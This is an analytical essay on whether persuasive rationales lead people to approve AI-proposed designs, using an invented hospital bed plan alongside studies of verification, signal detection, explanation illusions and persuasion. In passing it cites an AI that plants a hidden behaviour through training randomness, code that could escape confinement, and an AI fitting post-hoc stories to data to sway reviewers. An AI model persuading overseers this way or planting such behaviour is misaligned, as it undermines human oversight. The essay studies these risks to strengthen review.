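# Persuasive rationales and the approval of AI-proposed designs

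## Designs, rationales and what approval measures

Language models can now draft research plans, staffing policies, machine parts and rules for new institutions, and they usually attach reasons for adopting what they draft. The person who has to approve or reject a proposal often could not have written it and cannot fully assess it, so the attached reasons are a large part of the information they have. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and AI safety have each studied part of the question of whether such reasons lead people to approve more than they should.

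In an invented example, the board of a 400-bed hospital asks an AI system how to allocate its beds over the winter. The system proposes keeping 30 beds free for emergency admissions, moving planned surgery to the first half of the week, and putting the beds of four medical wards under a single coordinator. It supports the plan with three pages of argument, in which it describes a queueing simulation, explains why emergency patients now wait in corridors, and answers two objections that ward managers might raise. The board reads everything in one meeting and votes to adopt the plan.

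The plan is the *design*, a proposal for something to be built or done that people must judge before anyone knows its results. The three pages are the *rationale*: the reasons that come with a design, as distinct from its content. *Merit* is how well the design would do by the board's own considered standards if the hospital carried it out. The board members are the *reviewers*, and their vote is the verdict. Merit belongs to the plan alone. Had the system sent the same plan with one page of argument, or with none, just as many patients would lie in corridors in January. (This idealises a little, since nurses who find the reasons convincing may follow the plan more faithfully.)

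A rationale can raise approval for good reason. The simulation may be good evidence, and a board that ignored it might turn down a good plan. An informative rationale could reduce both *false approval*, which is approving a design that lacks merit, and *false rejection*, which is rejecting a design that has merit. The three pages are a concern if they would have been nearly as convincing had the system attached them to a bad plan.

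### Why a design is hard to judge

Some work is very easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to verify. Everybody knows the rules, and they immediately settle whether the grid is right.

The bed plan has none of these advantages. Its results arrive months after the vote and are mixed with the effects of other causes, so a mild flu season would make a poor plan look good. The board also sees only one plan. Whether to adopt it depends partly on what else the hospital could do, and a plan can improve on the present arrangement while falling well short of another that nobody drafted. The board's stated goal may also be incomplete. The board would probably say that it wants shorter waits, but it also wants dying patients to stay where they are at night, and it may not think to say so until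 a coordinator has moved one. A plan can therefore meet every requirement the board wrote down and still lack merit by standards its members would recognise as their own.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The usual reason for trusting designs that people could not have made themselves is that checking a design is easier than producing it. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, made this idea central to a research strategy. At the time, he led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. He proposed that AI systems should do most of the alignment research and people should focus on evaluating it. If evaluation is easier than generation, people can supervise work they could not do themselves, and with AI help they can keep supervising as the work gets harder.

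Leike supports the principle with several examples. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that a large class of formal problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. His most relevant example is academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Yet when the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

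That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on about 62% of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). More importantly, committees can agree for reasons that have little to do with merit. A well-written introduction that impresses one committee will tend to impress the other. Leike acknowledges part of this when he says that NeurIPS review may show only that people can judge whether a paper will get into NeurIPS, regardless of what it adds to knowledge. The papers also report completed work, whereas the reviewer of a design has no results to look at.

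Leike adds two caveats that bear on designs. Inputs built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. His example is training code in which a malicious system controls only the source of randomness and uses it to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. An evaluator who has never heard of the trick will miss it. He also leaves open how much of the advantage remains when evaluators cannot test what they are evaluating. Code that might escape its confinement has to pass review before anyone runs it, and he thinks rewriting such code could be easier than finding the flaw in it. Similarly, a hospital can pilot a bed plan on one ward but cannot test in advance how the plan will cope with a winter.

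Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, rejects the view that checking solutions is generally easy, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His counterexamples are household objects such as his keyboard, desk, refrigerator and water bottle. He argues that researching any one of them in depth will usually reveal flaws that the owner had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers do not know what to look for, their purchases do not reflect these flaws, and manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects the same problem with research delegated to AI systems, because the people delegating it do not fully understand what they want or know what to look for. He still thinks outsourcing most alignment work has a real chance of success, though he does not expect that kind of delegation to work as a rule.

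Wentworth doesn't say how many refrigerators are faulty, and he concedes that testing the claim would be costly. One reader replied that researching popular products had mostly turned up good features he had not known about. Both sides are therefore relying on impressions of how often ordinary goods have hidden flaws.

The logical point does not depend on the count. Leike's principle compares the effort of checking something with the effort of making it. A bad refrigerator does not refute it, since designing a better one would take far more work than finding the faults in this one. But checking can be easier than making and still take more effort than any buyer will put in. The hospital board would have needed a year to draft the plan, but it has one meeting to judge it, so its verdict depends mostly on whether an afternoon is enough to tell a good plan from a bad one. Wentworth's objection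 has more force on that question than Leike's examples, most of which come from fields where the standard of success is explicit or the user already has the product.

Defenders of delegation reasonably reply that reviewers need not work alone. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it, and AI systems can point out flaws. Leike reports an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. Such critiques help with flaws that a critic can name and a reviewer can recognise, but less with plans that violate a standard nobody has stated. Confirming many flaws also doesn't show that none remain.

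A reviewer who cannot check the design can still check the rationale for it. In an afternoon, the reviewer can see whether the three pages are consistent, whether the sums are right, and whether the author has answered the obvious objections. This is reasonable as long as good arguments are harder to write for bad designs than for good ones. If a system can write a fluent case for almost anything, the quality of the case is weaker evidence about the design, and a reviewer who has carefully checked the argument may have verified little else. Even a mathematical proof may not help. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagines an AI system that proves one refrigerator is best for a buyer by the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer could follow every step and still be unable to tell whether the premises describe those values correctly.

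Some rationales do make the design easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) gave people mazes to solve with advice from an AI system and measured *overreliance*, or following AI advice when it is wrong. In a small exploratory study with 31 participants, some saw an explanation that highlighted where the AI's route crossed a wall. They relied on wrong advice less than participants whose explanation stopped at that point. The highlight let participants check the route against the maze at a glance. A comparable rationale for the bed plan would have to identify the assumption most likely to be false and explain how the board could test it.

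### Discrimination, leniency and excess approval

A higher approval rate can mean that reviewers recognise more good designs or that they approve more bad ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint signals. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists personnel selection and jury verdicts among the theory's later uses, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

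The theory supposes that each design leaves the reviewer with an impression of some strength, and that the reviewer approves when the impression exceeds a threshold. Sound designs leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold admits some bad designs and shuts out some good ones. *Discrimination* is how well the verdicts separate good designs from bad. Its standard measure is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, in standard deviations:

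d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-approval rate)

The hit rate is the share of sound designs that reviewers approve, and the false-approval rate is the share of unsound designs they approve. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. When d' is 0, reviewers approve sound and unsound designs equally often.

*Leniency* is how readily a reviewer approves designs, regardless of their merit. The usual measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-approval rate)], where a negative c means a lean towards approval. Wording alone can change leniency. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones.

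*Excess approval* is the approval rate minus what the rate would be if reviewers fully knew each design's merit. It equals false approvals minus false rejections, as a share of all designs, so it can be zero even when reviewers make many mistakes of both kinds.

Take an invented example. Reviewers judge 100 designs, of which 50 are sound, once without rationales and once with them.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
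|---|---|---|
| Sound designs approved (of 50) | 35 | 42 |
| Unsound designs approved (of 50) | 15 | 25 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 67% |
| Excess approval | 0 points | 17 points |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 67% |
| d' | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| c | 0 | −0.50 |

Without rationales, the hit rate is 0.70 and the false-approval rate is 0.30, which gives d' = 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05. With rationales, the rates are 0.84 and 0.50, which gives d' = 0.994 − 0 = 0.99. The reviewers tell sound designs from unsound ones about as well as before, but they approve 17 more designs, seven sound and ten unsound, so the share of approved designs that are sound drops from 70% to 63%.

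The formula for d' in the last rows of the table assumes that impressions of sound and unsound designs follow normal curves of equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread doubtful for some tasks, and testing it requires graded scores rather than just yes-or-no verdicts. If the spreads differ, d' changes whenever leniency does, so a fall of 0.06 is weak evidence that reviewers became worse at telling sound designs from unsound ones. The shift in c could also have two causes. Reviewers may have lowered their standards, or the rationales may have made all designs, good or bad, look better by the same amount. The verdicts would be the same either way. Telling reviewers to be stricter would suit either cause, but withholding the rationale at first would make sense mainly for the second.

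Whether the rationales in this example do harm depends on how many of the designs are unsound. Suppose that 90 of the 100 are sound and that reviewers approve at the same rates as before. Without rationales, they approve 63 sound designs and 3 unsound ones, and 70% of their verdicts are correct. With rationales, they approve about 76 sound designs and 5 unsound ones, and about 81% of their verdicts are correct. Excess approval moves from −24 points to −9 because the reviewers were rejecting too many designs and the rationales corrected part of that error. Rationales make no difference to the share of correct verdicts when about 59% of the designs are sound. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of people who take advice from AI systems. Accepting more of the advice improves their decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can worsen them when it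 is less accurate.

Counting correct verdicts gives every mistake equal weight, but few hospitals would do so. In the pool with 90 sound designs, the rationales prevent 12.6 false rejections on average but add 2 false approvals. They do more harm than good if adopting an unsound design is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The share of sound designs may not be fixed either, because training a system on reviewers' approval could change the designs it proposes as well as the rationales it gives.

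### What different studies compare

Researchers can hold a design fixed and show its rationale to only some reviewers, chosen at random. Any difference in approval beyond sampling error is then due to the rationale. Because merit is the same for both groups, a rise in approval is an equal rise in excess approval. However, this comparison does not measure the level of excess approval. The 17-point rise in the table above was mostly a mistake, but the same rise would be mostly a gain in a pool of good designs.

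The comparison also needs a *recommendation-only condition*, which shows the AI system's verdict without reasons. The verdict alone can sway people, so a study that compares explained advice with no advice mixes the effect of the verdict with the effect of the reasons. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) included such a condition. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from AI outputs that were right 70% of the time. Compared with people without AI, c was 0.19 lower for those who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation and cues about uncertainty. Neither discrimination nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the conditions. This resembles the pattern in the invented example, but c does not measure approval here, because a lower c means that people said "present" more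 readily, and the AI's advice could equally be "absent". Judging word sets is also very different from judging hospital plans.

Other studies compare approval, or the scores that lead to it, with later outcomes. Only this comparison tests how well designs work in practice, and it can reveal excess approval that experiments with invented materials would miss. For instance, the scores of AI-generated research ideas fell after researchers carried the ideas out. But reviewers usually see the design and rationale together, so a disappointing result does not show which of them led to the high score. Hospitals also seldom carry out plans they reject, so these studies miss most false rejections.

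To measure discrimination, a study needs designs that researchers already know to be good or bad. Researchers usually get these by planting an error or by using tasks with a settled answer. This makes the study less realistic, since a planted flaw is always one that somebody knew how to describe.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed while they varied the attached account of how the assistant had reached it. The accounts ranged from none at all to eight steps, including a claim to have verified the criterion that a flawed recommendation broke. The models rejected over 99% of flawed recommendations whatever the account, but longer accounts led them to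 reject more correct ones. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models, while the two Anthropic models' judgments changed little.

A rationale can lower approval as well as raise it, at least when the reviewer is a machine instructed to verify claims. We need further evidence before assuming that the near-perfect detection carries over to designs. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models could always see the customer review that exposed each error, whereas a board reading a bed plan in October has nothing comparable to check it against.

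## How a rationale changes what a reviewer checks

A retired accountant on the hospital board reads the three-page rationale for the bed plan and begins to feel that she understands the plan. She decides whether to check anything further. To judge the plan, she needs a standard and something to compare it with, and the rationale offers both. Then she votes. A rationale can help or mislead her at each of these steps. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately, with people who were judging explanations or solving puzzles rather than approving plans, so their results are better evidence of how approval could go wrong than of how often it does.

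### The feeling of understanding

People tend to think they know how things work in more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Participants claimed less understanding after writing their explanations than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), so a general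 habit of overrating one's knowledge doesn't fully explain it.

Other researchers have found the illusion again. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, did so for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, also replicated the drop in ratings, but their results make it harder to interpret. Their participants rated six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. A control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. In the second experiment, ratings fell by 0.36 points for the device people had explained, by 0.44 for the devices they had not, and by 0.19 in the control group. About half the drop therefore seems to come from rating the same things twice. The rest did not depend on which device a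 person had tried to explain, which is awkward for the usual view that explaining something exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of that thing. It may just make people more modest. (More people also seem to have dropped out of the explaining group than the copying group, which could affect the comparison.)

These studies measure people's confidence before they receive an explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people who watch an explanation are especially prone to overestimate what they have understood. It cites Rozenblit and Keil for this, but their main comparison concerned what people could explain unaided. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. This is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a finding.

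People can mistake knowing a thing's purpose for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* draws this distinction for devices, which people may be able to operate with little idea of how the parts produce the result. Suppose an accountant reads a three-page proposal for a single coordinator to move patients to free beds across four wards. She learns what the coordinator is for, but whether the arrangement works depends on details such as how long it takes to clean a bed at night and whether the coordinator can overrule ward staff who say they have no free beds.

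Fernbach and colleagues (2013) studied political policies, which resemble designs more than zippers do. According to the abstract that Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asking people to explain in detail how a policy works made them less sure that they understood it and moderated their attitudes. Asking them to list their reasons for preferring a policy had neither effect. Much of a rationale consists of reasons for preferring a design, so a board member may be able to repeat them all without ever having worked out, even roughly, what would happen on a ward at two in the morning.

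### Irrelevant support

A feeling of understanding is useful to a reviewer if it tracks the quality of the explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant material weakens that link. Participants read short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation gave a mechanism, namely that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of both explanations added that brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which does not help explain the finding.

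*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises results from 81 novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it. Taking a course did not protect the students from the effect, though their group was small.

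The effect has held up reasonably well, though it is not large. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, in which neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. In their own online study of 430 people, it raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. In their classroom data, however, it lowered ratings of the good explanation. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one hardly changed (−0.04 without, 0.07 with). The irrelevant sentence put these students off even though they were not neuroscientists. But they rated explanations of only one finding, and the results varied a lot from year to year.

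Irrelevant support could make reviewers more lenient or make them worse at telling good work from bad. The 2008 results suggest the latter, because the neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations in particular. Later studies fit leniency better. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students, and in the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of good and bad explanations alike. Adding brain images to the text made no further difference. Väth and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the effect of neuroscience depended on the quality of the explanation.

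Something that makes good and bad explanations equally more appealing can still lead to wrong choices if only some explanations have it. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. If every plan that reached the hospital board came with equally impressive reasons, the board might just approve more plans. But if an AI-drafted plan with three polished pages competes with a ward manager's half-page plan, the board may choose the wrong one. In the same paper, 322 people judged longer explanations more satisfying whether or not they contained neuroscience, and language models make explanations very easy to lengthen.

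Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested something closer to a review of proposals. He told 200 people with postgraduate degrees that conference organisers often select research from short abstracts, and asked them to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts. He had added a sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence and its equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the symbols referred to nothing in the abstract.

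On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the nonsense sentence scored 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields such as education. Among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, it was −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reading a lot of research did not seem to help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson acknowledges that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields.

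An advantage of 4.7 points would change the decision on borderline abstracts and few others. Eriksson's participants also earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so they had little reason to puzzle over an equation. A hospital board has more reason to, but when the accountant reaches the paragraph on the queueing simulation, she is in much the same position as Eriksson's sociologists. She can see that somebody has done some mathematics, but not whether it has anything to do with her wards.

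### Deciding whether to check

Eriksson, like Weisberg and colleagues, asked people for ratings and did not observe whether an impressive explanation made them stop looking for faults. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that it can. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have investigated enough. Nguyen proposes that this signal is often a sense of clarity, so people stop investigating when everything seems to fit.

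This rule is sensible as long as clarity usually comes from understanding. People who understand a subject find it easier to sort cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on. But an account can give people the same sense of ease without the understanding. Someone who wants to mislead has an advantage, because an account is easier to make clear when it doesn't have to be accurate. Readers then stop inquiring before they find the flaw. Nguyen's two case studies are conspiracy theories and the standardised, quantified values of bureaucracies, both of which let people explain and classify a great deal very quickly.

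After reading the three pages, the accountant can explain why patients wait in corridors, sort last winter's delays by cause, and answer a question from another member. A rationale for a bad plan might have given her the same abilities. Nguyen writes mainly about manipulators, but an honest author who leaves out the complications could have the same effect.

Nguyen offers an argument and examples but does not measure how often clarity ends an inquiry too early. Clarity can also help a reviewer find faults, which are hard to see in a plan that nobody can follow. Vasconcelos et al. base their account of overreliance on this possibility, which is the main reply to the claim that explanations always mislead. In their model, people weigh the effort of checking advice, or of doing the task themselves, against the ease of accepting the advice and the risk that it is wrong. An explanation should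 reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier. They suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

Five experiments tested the model on the mazes mentioned earlier. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI system whose accuracy was usually 80%. Explanations showed the route to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, that route went through a wall. The second and third experiments reused data from earlier ones, so the total of 731 people is smaller than the sum of the rows.

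| What varied | Participants | Effect on overreliance or on the value of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether participants saw the route highlighted | 340 | Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50×50), with no clear effect in smaller ones |
| Route highlighted on the maze or written out in words | 340 (170 new) | More overreliance with the written route, in medium and large mazes |
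| How obvious the explanation made an error | 286 (31 new) | The least overreliance with the most obvious marking |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Pay that participants would give up to see the explanation | 76 | Higher value in harder mazes, and for highlighting than for words |

The written route was a string of directions ("left, up, right"). It contained the same information as the highlighting, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. In an exploratory analysis, overreliance did not differ between the written route and no explanation. If the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, overreliance should have been higher with the written route, so the result is some evidence against that idea, although a list of directions isn't very persuasive prose.

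Overreliance fell to 0% when the explanation coloured the part of the route beyond the wall, but this figure is based on only about 45 wrong suggestions, roughly three for each of 15 people. The estimated effect of highlighting in easy mazes was close to zero, with a 95% interval from about −1.7 to 2.2 on the scale of the statistical model. That interval includes 1.7, the effect in the hardest mazes, so highlighting may have helped just as much in easy mazes.

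Vasconcelos et al. state their model in words. A simple version of the decision to check would be that the reviewer checks when

q × s × L > C

where q is the chance she gives to the plan being unsound, s is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss from adopting an unsound plan, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose that the accountant starts with q = 0.3 and s = 0.5, and that she would give 200 hours of her time to avoid the loss. Checking is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 200 = 30 hours to her. If it would take 20 hours, she checks.

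Now suppose that a clear rationale halves the time needed to check the plan to 10 hours, but also convinces her that the chance of a bad plan is only 5%. Checking would save her an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 hours, which is less than the 10 it takes, so she skips it even though it has become quicker. This saves her 10 hours if the reasons were good evidence, but if a bad plan could have come with the same reasons, they have persuaded her to skip a check that had a fair chance of exposing it.

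The maze experiments were designed mostly to test how the effort of checking affects reliance on AI. Vasconcelos et al. tried to neutralise the effects of trust. They referred to the system only as "the AI", called its answers suggestions, and reminded people that they could reject them. Participants had also practised with the system and seen it make mistakes. The experiments therefore refute the claim that explanations never reduce overreliance, but they don't show how far a persuasive rationale lowers a reviewer's suspicion of a plan. Experiments with explained AI advice in medicine address that question more directly. The effect of the bonus is encouraging for high-stakes decisions, but a reviewer responds to her own stake, and most of the loss from a bad bed plan would fall on patients.

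Vasconcelos et al. point out that their explanations were also ideal, since every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly crossed a wall. They do not know whether their results extend to open-ended tasks, tasks without a settled answer, or lower-quality explanations. The bed plan could be wrong because it assumes that wards discharge most patients before noon. If the three pages state this assumption, the board can compare it with last winter's discharge times in a few minutes. Otherwise, the pages may make it easier to check every part of the plan except the faulty assumption.

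### Borrowed criteria and comparisons

Even a reviewer who checks a plan needs a criterion for judging it and a baseline to compare it with. The accountant might take both from the three pages, which use hours spent waiting in corridors as the criterion and last winter as the baseline. Both choices are reasonable, and she can verify the figures. But suppose that corridor waits averaged nine hours last winter, that the plan would cut them to seven, and that simply discharging patients earlier in the day would cut them to six. She could confirm the figures for last winter and the plan without learning that earlier discharge would reduce waits further. A criterion can also mislead if it leaves out something the board cares about, such as letting dying patients stay where they are at night. Nguyen's bureaucratic case applies here, since a single number makes plans easy to compare and can leave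 people feeling that they understand what matters about them.

A rationale can also supply an interpretation of evidence the reviewer already has. In *Using Models to Persuade*, the economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) describe a persuader who proposes a model, an account of how past events bear on the question at hand, without inventing or hiding data. His listener adopts the model if it makes the data more probable than her previous model did. The persuader has an advantage because he sees the data before he chooses the model.

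Suppose that the hospital tries the bed plan on one ward for six weeks. The ward misses its target in each of the first three weeks and meets it in each of the next three. The accountant starts from the assumption that the plan has the same chance p of success every week, and before the pilot she considers every value of p equally likely. Under that assumption, the probability of exactly this record is

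∫₀¹ (1 − p)³ p³ dp = (3! × 3!) / 7! = 1/140.

With three successes in six weeks, her estimate for the seventh week is (3 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 50%.

The rationale's alternative explanation is that the coordinator was still learning the job for the first three weeks, so only the later weeks show how the plan performs. This explanation has two unknown success rates, one for the first three weeks and one for the last three. The probability of three failures is ∫₀¹ (1 − p)³ dp = 1/4, and the probability of three successes is also 1/4, so the whole record has probability 1/16. The forecast now uses only the last three weeks and becomes (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

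This account fits the record 8.75 times as well as the accountant's own (140/16). All the facts are accurate and the arithmetic is correct. If she behaves like the listener in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, she adopts the account and treats a pilot that succeeded half the time as evidence for the plan.

Somebody placed the change after the third week because the results changed there. A person who expected a change but hadn't seen the results could have placed it after any of the first five weeks.

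| Change after week | Probability of the record | Forecast for week seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/120 | 57% |
| 2 | 1/60 | 67% |
| 3 | 1/16 | 80% |
| 4 | 1/60 | 75% |
| 5 | 1/120 | 67% |

If each place was equally likely beforehand, the average probability of the record is 0.0225, only 3.15 times as high as under a constant rate. Weighting each possible change by how well it fits gives a forecast of about 75%.

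The accountant should also ask how likely any change was in the first place. If she thought before the pilot that a change was as likely as not, her forecast should be about 69%. If she gave it one chance in ten, her forecast should be about 56%. The full factor of 8.75 would be appropriate if the hospital had a reason to pick week three in advance, such as the coordinator's training being scheduled to end then. She would still have to weigh that factor against how plausible she found the training explanation.

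Stories of this kind are easy to find. Suppose each week's result on the ward were a fair coin toss, with no change in the underlying rate. Six weeks would then have 64 equally likely records. In 34 of them, at least one story with a single change would fit better than a constant rate and raise the forecast for the seventh week. A persuader who can also consider other kinds of change, or exclude an awkward week by citing a flu outbreak, would find a suitable story more often. An AI system can try many such stories in the time the board takes to read one.

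Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that persuasion has limits, because an account that fits the record better tends to move beliefs less. An account on which everything in the record was bound to happen fits perfectly and gives the listener no reason to change her mind about anything. They derive a general bound from this trade-off. Whatever account she adopts, her final probability for a claim cannot exceed her initial probability divided by the probability of the record under her original account. In the pilot, the bound allows an increase by a factor of up to 140, which rules out very little. A longer, more detailed record can loosen the bound further, because any exact sequence of events becomes less probable as it gets longer. A board that asks for more data may therefore also give a persuader more to interpret.

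The theory assumes that listeners do not come up with their own alternative accounts and do not discount an account because somebody chose it after seeing the results. Real reviewers sometimes do both. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between persuaders favours accounts that fit the record better. Opposing advocates might therefore help, but an account that fits better can still be false, as the coin tosses show.

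### Judging the author

By the time she votes, the accountant has checked some sums, accepted a way of measuring success and formed a forecast. She may have mostly verified the three-page rationale rather than the plan. If she realises this, she might ask instead whether to trust its author. Suppose an experienced ward manager has told the board that the plan will fail. The board now has two conflicting sources that both claim to know more than it does.

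In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can have good grounds for believing one expert over another when she cannot assess their evidence herself. He considers five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their qualifications, their interests or biases, and their track records.

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from arguments she cannot fully follow. If one expert repeatedly rebuts the other's points and the other has no answer, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though it is weak because some people are better at debating. The three pages give the board even weaker evidence. They answer two objections from ward managers, but the AI system chose those objections, and no ward manager has replied to the answers.

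Agreement among experts is also less informative than it looks if they all rely on the same source. Goldman argues that followers who would believe whatever a guru said add nothing to his testimony. Asking a language model to review its own plan could be nearly as uninformative. An AI system is hard to judge by its qualifications, and the board cannot look up the system's interests, if it has any.

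That leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence. An ordinary person cannot judge an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse, but anyone can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. Enough successful predictions give the novice a reason to trust the next calculation without understanding it. The accountant could ask for the forecasts that came with the system's earlier bed plans, and for what happened on the wards afterwards. She would also need to know whether those plans were as difficult as this one, and whether the hospital kept a record of the ones that failed.

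## Experiments in which the right answer was known

Nobody will know whether the bed plan is sound until the winter is over. When a question has a settled answer, such as which illness a patient turned out to have, researchers can compare how often people follow advice with and without an explanation, separately for right and wrong advice. Following right advice stands in for approving a sound design, and following wrong advice stands in for false approval.

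Splitting the results by whether the AI's advice was right matters because accepting more advice, without judging it any better, can raise accuracy when most of the advice is right. Suppose an AI system is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and its reasons make people follow its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 percentage points.

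### Explained diagnoses

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students in China, who each worked through 15 cases, for 3,855 decisions in all. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and then divided the points again. Students earned more the closer their points came to the true diagnosis. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count. The model was right in about 73% of cases.

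Accuracy means the share of points students placed on the true diagnosis. Reasons raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, students gained about 3.3 points overall. If both effects stayed the same size, reasons would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time. The exact sizes are uncertain. In a draft called *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna and colleagues also put the gain and the loss at 4.3 and 4.6 points, and elsewhere at 6.0 and 4.4.

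In the draft, they also split the results by whether the student's first diagnosis was right.

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Accuracy before advice | After recommendation only | After recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

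Students who started with the right diagnosis and then saw wrong advice lost the most accuracy. They initially put about 80% of their points on the true diagnosis, but only 36% after a bare recommendation and 21% after a recommendation with reasons. The recommendation alone therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the drop seen when reasons were given.

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students must have believed the AI to be. Let p be the share of points a student first gives to the diagnosis that the AI goes on to recommend, and μ the AI's accuracy. If the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule says the student should afterwards give the recommended diagnosis

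pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4].

A student who starts at 40% and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time should move to about 88%. If she moves to 95%, she is treating the AI as if it were right about 88% of the time.

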